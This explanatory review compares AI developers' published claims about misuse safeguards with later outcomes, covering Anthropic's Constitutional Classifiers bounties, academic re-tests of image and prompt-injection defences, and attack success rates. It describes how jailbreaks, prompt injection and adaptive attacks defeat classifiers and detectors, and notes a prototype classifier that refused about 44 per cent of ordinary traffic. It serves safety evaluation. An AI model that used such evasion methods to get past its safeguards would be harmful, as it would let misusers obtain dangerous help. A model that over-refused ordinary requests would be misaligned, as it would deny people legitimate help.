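# AI developers' estimates of their own safeguards compared with later outcomes

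## What developers claim about safeguards and how a claim can be checked

A safeguard is any measure an AI developer uses to try to stop people from using a model for harm, or to stop the model from causing harm itself. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to models that write software, explain laboratory methods and work through long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or make a weapon. In 2025 these three companies put stronger safeguards around new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help people make biological weapons. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review advised by representatives of 30 countries, describes these decisions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

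When a release relies on safeguards, developers publish figures and judgements about how well those safeguards work. Later events sometimes provide evidence about those claims, such as when an outside tester gets past the safeguards or a member of the public posts a way around them. The claim and the event are often about different things, which makes them hard to compare.

### What the safeguards act on

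In refusal training, the developer uses examples and feedback to train the model itself to decline requests that could help someone do harm. This safeguard fails when the model answers a harmful request unlike those in its training. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and the full *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game with attackers.

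A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which one classifier checks every incoming request and a second reads the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. Anthropic uses a two-stage version for cybersecurity, described in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. In Anthropic's version, a probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a second AI model. The verdicts of the probe and the second model together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

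A classifier can miss a harmful request, by accident or because the user has tricked it, or it can block a harmless one, which is a false positive. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a classifier or monitor catches, so it doesn't count false positives. A classifier that blocked every request would have perfect recall, even though it would also block every harmless request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

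In monitoring, automated systems and human reviewers check the record of use for misuse, either as it happens or afterwards. The developer can then suspend an account, ban the user or go to the police. OpenAI says monitors can stop malicious users "before they have achieved an unacceptable scale of harm", in a description reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This implies that some harmful answers will go out before anyone reacts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and reduces risk only if an alert leads to a timely response. Monitoring can fail because the signal is out of date, because nobody acts on the alert, or because a banned user comes back under another name.

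Developers combine these measures and call the result defence in depth. A published figure for the model alone can therefore differ a good deal from one for the whole product.

### From a block rate to a risk

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, though testers disagree about how many it must cover. Anthropic defines it as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly, as a procedure that turns a question into one the model answers as it would without restrictions. The procedure must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

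Red-teaming, in which hired or invited testers try to defeat the safeguards, often yields an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in that test that succeed. Even when this rate is low, repeated attempts can make a success likely. If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 per cent for one attempt, nearly 10 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. The hundred attempts could come from one person or from a hundred people trying once each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to 392 attempts, the limit per request in one published study, and gets 98 per cent.

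Real attempts are not independent. The figure would be lower if some requests have almost no chance of working however often someone repeats them, or if the provider bans the account long before the hundredth try. It would be higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains with safeguards in place. A block rate is one input to it. Others include how many people will try to get past the safeguards, how long they will try before giving up, what else they need to do damage, and what they could have got elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues show one way to combine these inputs for a hypothetical developer. Red-teamers record how long they need to get each harmful request answered. The developer then uses a model of attackers' patience to estimate the expected harm given that delay, and compares the estimate with a threshold fixed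 beforehand. They wrote the paper because they thought the field had no systematic way to turn safeguard test results into usable risk estimates.

### Five kinds of claim

The claims that look most precise are measured rates. After outside researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that it blocked that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anyone with access to the technique and the system could repeat the measurement. However, the figure covers only one technique and predicts little about the next one. A measured rate is a frequency within a set of attacks that the tester chose, so it is not the probability that the safeguards will block the attacks that users choose after deployment.

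Developers also report null results, which are tests that found no jailbreak of the kind sought. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. That statement would remain true if someone found one later, but the discovery would weaken what readers had inferred from it. How much would depend on the testers' skill and on how much more effort the later attacker spent.

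Developers commonly compare a new model's safeguards with earlier ones at launch. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model", and OpenAI wrote of "even stronger safeguards" for its model Astra. Running the same attacks against the old and new systems would test such a claim. However, the comparison doesn't show how strong the new safeguards are, since both sets may be weak. If the newer model is also more capable, the residual risk can be larger even with better safeguards.

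Developers release a model once they judge its safeguards sufficient. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the company said it believes Astra's safeguards meet that standard. The standard combines an estimate of the risk with a decision about how much risk is acceptable, so it is hard to say what would contradict a claim to have met it. A single jailbreak would not, and even a serious incident might fall within the small remaining risk that the company had accepted. Graded words have a similar problem. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misaligned behaviour, as distinct from misuse, as "low rather than very low", which indicates the direction of the change but not its size.

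An explicit probability of harm might read "a 2 per cent chance that someone uses this model in an attack causing more than a stated amount of damage within twelve months". This is the only one of the five types of claim that others can score directly for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them occurs. To score the other four types, a reader first has to guess what probability the developer had in mind, so the score depends on that guess.

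Such probabilities are rare, and none of the Anthropic and OpenAI statements quoted here contains one. At least 12 companies have now published safety frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues found that these typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. In its statements on Fable 5, Anthropic came closest to a forecast in June 2026, when it said that "it is likely that universal jailbreaks will eventually be found". This gives no numerical probability or date, so later events could hardly show it to be wrong.

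A single forecast cannot show whether a developer is well calibrated, even if it gives a number. Checking calibration takes a series of forecasts, and the series would have to be very long for a stated risk of one in ten thousand per year. Forecasts of more frequent events, such as the public appearance of a jailbreak that meets an agreed standard, are much easier to score.

### When claim and outcome are comparable

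A fair comparison between a developer's estimate and a later outcome uses the same version of the safeguards, class of harm, threshold for success and kind of attacker for both.

A product has several versions at once, and they change quickly, sometimes within days. In its tests of single harmful requests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67 per cent of the time when testers reached it through the programming interface with no standing instructions. On the consumer site, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation, the rate was 99.53 per cent. Both figures exclude the real-time classifiers and monitoring that customers would also face. A harmful answer obtained through the programming interface without those instructions does not disprove the figure for the consumer site. Similarly, a repair made in July does not make a claim from June correct,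 because the claim was about the system as it was in June.

The class of harm matters because developers use different safeguards for different dangers. Those two percentages are averages over 16 policy areas, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the preceding release on the bare interface came from questions about illegal drugs. They don't show how well the cybersecurity classifiers perform. A high success rate is also weak evidence of danger if the test prompts aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" prompts used in one large published comparison and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activities.

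Most public disputes about safeguards are over what counts as a failure. The trade outlet SC Media reported that a public bounty on Fable 5, with some 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on specific tasks. The safeguards failed if task-specific jailbreaks count, but not if only a universal one does. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another dispute, in which an independent hacker announced a jailbreak days after the launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

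Researchers also measure attack success by inconsistent standards, often without noticing. The study that allowed 392 tries per request reported 89 per cent success for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rival had only one try. They also show that mistakes by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack has worked, can make equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

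Clymer and colleagues assume in their argument that the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and they require the red team to be more competent than such a person on average. A break by a well-funded team of specialists would not refute that argument. The number of attempts also matters. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers using prompt injection, which relies on specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards, succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts.

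Developers could set most of these terms before testing starts. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asks developers to state the requirement their safeguards must meet and the attackers they must stop, and only then to gather evidence.

### A jailbreak in a test, a jailbreak in public, and harm

Even a fair comparison can use the wrong kind of outcome. A jailbreak in a test shows that the safeguards can be bypassed under the test's conditions, which may be easier than real use (for instance, because testers aren't banned) or harder. A published jailbreak is available to people with bad intentions, at least until the developer blocks it, but it may give them nothing new. Anthropic proposes to judge jailbreaks partly by capability gain, meaning how far they take a user beyond what other available tools already offer.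 By that measure, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would provide no capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw.

For harm to occur, someone must want to cause it and complete all the other steps, so a public jailbreak is weak evidence that harm followed. The absence of known harm is weak evidence that safeguards work, because few people may have tried to cause harm, or nobody may have traced the damage back to a model. Harm can also occur without a jailbreak, when a model answers the request anyway.

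The record mostly lacks evidence of this last kind. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited, and that without more incident reporting and monitoring it is difficult to tell how much current practices reduce risk. They also find little evidence on how well technical safeguards work across the many real uses of the models, and they note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. According to the 2025 update, this is partly because models and attacks change so fast that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect data systematically. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both contain provisions on reporting serious incidents. When the 2026 report appeared in February, Bengio and colleagues thought it was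 too early to assess in detail how such rules would affect actual risks.

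## Published defences that were tested again by other researchers

Academic papers on safeguards, which researchers usually call defences, allow a cleaner comparison than most company claims. One group publishes a defence with a figure for how well it withstands attack, and a second group then attacks it, often using the first group's code and keeping to the limits the first group set. This meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, so a gap between the two groups' figures mostly reflects the quality of the testing. The second group nearly always uses adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence.

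### Image classifiers, 2018 and 2020

Researchers first retested published defences on a large scale with programs that label pictures. An attacker tries to make such a program give the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Defence papers report accuracy under attack, where higher is better. This is the share of pictures the program still labels correctly when the attacker may alter each pixel by up to a stated amount (in many of these tests, about 3 per cent of its range).

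Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The researchers left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that assumed a less informed attacker. They defeated six of the nine completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set. The nine were nearly all the defences of their kind at the conference, so the choice of targets explains little of the result. The two that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacks as well as ordinary pictures. For one of these two, the original paper had claimed only 16 per cent accuracy.

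Almost no defence paper included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether defences tested this way held up. They picked thirteen from three top conferences, taking only one wherever two shared an idea, and published the result for every one. They got past all thirteen. Before publication they wrote to the researchers behind the defences, and every group that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

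In this selection of results, the 2018 rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the 2020 rows from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | Re-test | Reported accuracy under attack | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
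| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The 43.9 per cent for mixup inference looks respectable until one sees that the same model scored 42.5 per cent without the defence.

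Re-tests can also be wrong. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported that their attack cut the accuracy of a defence called Stochastic Activation Pruning to 0 per cent. Two years later, one of the defence's inventors and one of the re-testers published a correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). The re-test had left out a step of the defence. With that step restored, the 2018 attack failed, and the original claim stood until a modified attack cut accuracy to 0.1 per cent. Dhillon and Carlini could find the error only because both groups had released their code.

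Researchers have since continued to publish defences, and others have continued to test them again. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few methods that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind retested twelve published defences for language models (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They chose the defences to cover four approaches: extra instructions in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate detector models, and checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about. They tested two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection,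 in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model processes for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

These papers report attack success rates, so a lower figure means a stronger defence. Most of the twelve defences were originally reported to have rates near zero, but the re-testers got above 90 per cent against most of them. The Meta SecAlign paper reported a rate of 2 per cent for its method, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, and the re-test found 96 per cent. The re-test rates for RPO and Circuit Breakers were 98 and 100 per cent. The DataSentinel paper reported that its detector missed almost no attacks, but the re-testers got past it in every case. They checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring program.

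The re-testers ran both a fixed attack that used a standard template from the AgentDojo test suite and an adaptive search of up to 800 tries per task on seven of the defences. All the figures below are attack success rates that the re-testers measured.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
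| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, so anyone testing a new defence on that model with that attack could have reported a 0 per cent attack success rate even if the defence did nothing. The choice of model also mattered more than most of the defences. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the adaptive search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any defence except PIGuard. PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

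The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The human result combines many people's attempts, however, and only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

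On one task, 11.1 per cent of contestants' submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, compared with 0.4 per cent when it was defended by MELON. The researchers counted MELON as a failure because at least one contestant got past it, but it made each attempt far less likely to succeed, which lowers the residual risk if attackers give up early. Other defences did not reduce the success rate. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3 per cent without it. Each comparison is based on a single task, and the contestants varied widely in skill.

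### Re-tests and replies in 2026

Two inventors of Meta SecAlign have since accepted that fixed tests overstate the strength of its training method. They were part of the team behind *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which applied the method to a newer model. Fixed attacks succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time, while an attacker model trained specifically against the defence succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time, close to the 97.9 per cent it managed with no defence. The attacker model came from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes one of DataSentinel's inventors. That team tested eight defences on 13 sets of tasks and found none that resisted adaptive attack while leaving the model good at its ordinary work.

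Other papers report similar gaps for single defences. JBShield's inventors reported a 0 per cent attack success rate in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports rates of up to 53.4 per cent against its jailbreak detector and up to 30.7 per cent against the full system. For DataSentinel, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares a reported rate of 0 per cent with a re-measured rate of 100 per cent.

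The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average attack success rate across several defences on a small model rose from 21.7 per cent under the strongest fixed attack to 41.8 per cent under the strongest adaptive one. Results also depend on how the re-testers set up a defence. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign let through 32.0 per cent of attacks when they arrived as ordinary user input and 20.4 per cent when they arrived in the separate channel it reserves for outside data.

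Several of these papers end by proposing a replacement defence. Peng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 9.0 per cent against theirs, and Derya and Sunar report 7 per cent. Both teams used adaptive attacks, which is better practice than using a fixed list of attacks, but each team was again testing its own defence. The thirteen defences of 2020 are a reason for caution, because most of their inventors had also run adaptive attacks.

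*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to make a model reveal secrets, across nine configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A planted secret is probably much easier for a program to recognise than dangerous advice, so the result may not apply to defences against misuse.

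### Where the gaps came from

The most common error was to test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which predicts little about how it will perform against new ones. The test is even weaker when the developers have used similar attacks to build the defence, because this amounts to tuning on the test set. JBShield's developers, for example, calibrated their detector on samples from the same family of attacks they then tested it on. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

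Many authors searched for new attacks, but their searches were weak. The ensemble diversity defence in the first table is an example. Its inventors ran their main attacks for ten steps and reported 48 per cent accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times larger, accuracy fell to 26 per cent. It fell to 20 per cent with 50 steps, 10 per cent with 250 steps, and 7 per cent with three repeats. Most of the gap had therefore come from the settings of an attack the inventors already had. A second existing attack, repeated a few times, reduced accuracy to zero. In other papers the attack code was faulty. The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40 per cent accuracy even when the attacker could change pictures drastically. Its inventors took this as a sign of strength, but Tramèr and colleagues correctly concluded that the attack was not working.

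Testing a defence with too few attempts has the same effect. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a test that lets an attacker adjust over several rounds. The success rate was only 0 to 1 per cent when they counted just the first round. In the search by Nasr and colleagues, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. A test that stopped after ten attempts would have missed at least half of the successes.

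A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is generally incapable. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), no attacks succeeded against a small undefended model, but it had completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks and could hardly carry out an attacker's instructions either. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) identifies an error that stronger attacks would not expose. The measured benefit of one defence appeared or vanished depending on what text the testers let the defence read during scoring.

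Some errors make defences look worse than they are. A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI judges did no better than chance on average, and that some reported gains in attack success came from the judges' errors. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by checking results by hand, and Peng and colleagues did so in their main test by requiring six separate verdicts to agree. Yin and colleagues used a single model as judge, so their figures deserve somewhat less weight.

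### From prototypes to products

The re-testers chose which defences to test, and they left out some of those most likely to survive. Athalye and colleagues excluded the two defences that came with proofs. Nasr and colleagues skipped designs such as CaMeL, in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any outside material, because most of their attacks were bound to fail against them. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* still listed it as unknown whether defences of this type withstand a strong adaptive attack. Because of these omissions, "twelve out of twelve" is not an estimate of the share of all defences that would fail.

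These studies also don't measure how hard a defence is to break. Nasr and colleagues say this was not their aim. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and when they tested detectors, they let the attacker see the detector's confidence score after each try, a score that a company has no reason to show its users. A re-measured attack success rate of 90 per cent means that a capable and well-informed attacker can usually get through. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary misusers who would.

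Most of the defences were academic prototypes, but Model Armor is a Google product, and Meta and Protect AI released two of the other detectors. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences mainly one at a time, but report that their attacks also got past several detectors in combination. A commercial system may behave differently because its classifiers can be larger and its provider can suspend an account long before it reaches the automated search's limit of 800 tries.

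## Developers' own tests and public challenges

AI companies test their safeguards before release, pay outsiders to attack them and occasionally invite the public to try. Anthropic did all three with a design called Constitutional Classifiers and published enough detail to show why the results differed so much. OpenAI has published safeguard figures since 2023, but few can be compared with a later measurement of the same thing.

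### Constitutional Classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. A language model writes many sample requests and answers under these rules, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on the samples. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the system to defend against universal jailbreaks, because an untrained person trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need reliable answers to many questions.

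Their paper and the company's announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), cover three tests, which differed in almost every respect.

| | Prototype bounty | Automated test | Public demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Later version built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exact version not stated |
| Questions | Ten on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ten on chemical weapons | Eight on chemical weapons |
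| An answer counts if it has | Half the detail an unguarded model gives | A quarter of the topics an unguarded model covers, and at least two harmful ones | Enough overlap with an unguarded model's answer, as judged by Claude |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 machine-generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | None by people during the test | About 3,700 hours |
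| Result | No report answered all ten | 4.4% of attacks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | Four participants passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the bounty, Anthropic paid outsiders up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions their jailbreak answered. It invited 405 people and counted as active those who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered more than five when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The well-known "3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate of the time participants spent. The mean was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported data.

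The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Anthropic could not have sold the product in that state, so the null result is weak evidence about any version customers would accept.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not count it, because it traced the result to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report is reasonable if the claim is about the classifier, but less so if it is about the whole product, which is what an attacker faces. However, many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, so the partial successes probably overstate how much dangerous information came out.

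### From 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent

The fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent comes from the automated test, which used a different system. The researchers made the prompts by combining published jailbreak methods, new ones from internal testing and ways of transforming text. According to the announcement, there were 10,000 prompts. Sharma and colleagues report the result for held-out attempts, and describe a held-out set of 5,681 built with methods they had excluded from the classifiers' training data.

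Holding methods back makes this a better test than most of the fixed lists used to evaluate the academic defences. But the list was still fixed, so no prompt changed in response to a refusal. The researchers also chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives. If that dataset included the held-out prompts, the result somewhat overstates how well the safeguard works.

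The researchers had discarded every prompt that failed against a model trained only to be helpful, so the 86 per cent figure covers only attacks with some promise and is not the rate at which jailbreaks generally work on Claude. In a sample of queries people had typed during the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14 per cent of the time against Claude without classifiers and 0.5 per cent of the time with the prototype. In both tests, the classifiers cut the success rate by around 95 per cent or slightly more. The absolute rates differ mainly because the prompts and the standards for success differ, and neither pair of figures estimates what real attackers would achieve.

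These later classifiers produced far fewer false positives than the prototype. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. False positives were more common in chemistry. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 1.5 per cent of a more ordinary set of chemistry exam questions.

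### The public demo

Anthropic opened a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions in sequence. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and substantially rework the prompt for other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

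The reported number of participants, 339, matches the number who passed the first question, so it appears to leave out anyone who tried and failed it. The participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model.

The announcement had warned that the method might not prevent every universal jailbreak. Even so, the demo made the bounty result weaker evidence, because a similar number of hours produced the opposite result. Anthropic had loosened the classifiers to make them usable, which may partly explain the difference. Anthropic points out that the demo was also easier because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could have patched them. Because these conditions changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

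The demo is also relevant to the only risk estimate that Sharma and colleagues based on a test result. They imagined a weapon-making process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, a user has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step. With the safeguards, the user gets a full answer for 60 per cent of the steps and a half-detailed answer for the rest, which gives only a 50 per cent chance of completing the step. Under these assumptions, the safeguards cut the chance of completing all 50 steps by a factor of about 100,000.

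Sharma and colleagues took the 60 per cent from their most successful participant, which is a cautious choice. Their calculation also assumes that a user's success at each step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption because it works on all the steps, and a good one removes most of the 100,000-fold protection. They present the model as an illustration, not an estimate.

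### The successor of January 2026

Anthropic kept testing the older design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 695,000 red-teaming queries against a version that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Participants found 13 serious attacks, four of which got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four.

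Some of these attacks get past the classifiers but leave the attacker with a less capable model. The researchers applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, and its score on the hardest part of GPQA fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one and 49 per cent under the other. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the loss varied so much between attacks that somebody could probably find one that caused less.

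The new design reads the request and the answer together, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. Its final form pairs a probe with a larger classifier, as Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards do, and the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier. Anthropic tested each stage of the design in a paid bounty with eight questions. In the table, a serious finding is an attack that answered at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model.

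| System | Queries | Serious findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
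| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Anthropic reported 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, based on one such vulnerability in about 198,000 queries.

That figure and the earlier 4.4 per cent, or 44 per thousand, measure different things, so the almost 9,000-fold difference between them does not show that the safeguards became that much stronger. The 4.4 per cent is the share of finished attack prompts that drew out at least one harmful answer. The 198,000 queries include every false start and small variation that people typed while developing an attack. Only an attack that got answers to six or more questions counted as a finding, so a query that extracted a single harmful answer lowered the rate. Sending more hopeless queries would also lower it.

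The 2026 paper has a figure more comparable to the 4.4 per cent. The probe alone let through about 1.4 per cent of attacks in a set of some 7,000 saved exchanges from human red-teaming. The comparison is still imperfect because the prompts come from a different source and the test covers only one component.

A better comparison is with the older design in the same table, whose rate of serious findings was 3.7 times that of the final system. At that rate, 198,000 queries would have produced three or four serious findings on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none if findings are independent. In the meantime, Anthropic had also replaced four of the bounty's eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and given participants practice questions with marking guides. The evidence favours a real improvement, but it is weaker than the number of queries suggests.

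The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on how the term is defined. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, but in their results they count only attacks that got answers to all eight. The one serious finding against the final system must have involved answers to six or seven questions, so it could be a universal jailbreak under the footnote's definition but not under the stricter one.

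Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without answering all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks against the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's null result was therefore accurate for the people who took part but did not hold for specialists. Cunningham and colleagues report no such jailbreak of the final system.

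The reductions in false positives and added computation are better established than the gains in strength, though the size of the drop in false positives depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced that refusals had dropped by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 is the increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations in 2025. The older design had refused 0.073 per cent of traffic in production, and the drop from that figure is 32 per cent. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions. Its 0.05 per cent comes from a month-long shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and covers all flagged queries, harmless or not. The added computation fell from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, although Anthropic calculated the two percentages for different Claude models.

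### OpenAI's early figures

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, based on a set of prompts in its internal evaluations. The figure is relative, so it could describe a fall from 50 per cent to 9 per cent or from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that jailbreaks of GPT-4 still existed, and the many that users later posted do not contradict the 82 per cent figure. An outsider would need the same prompts and the March 2023 versions of both models to check it.

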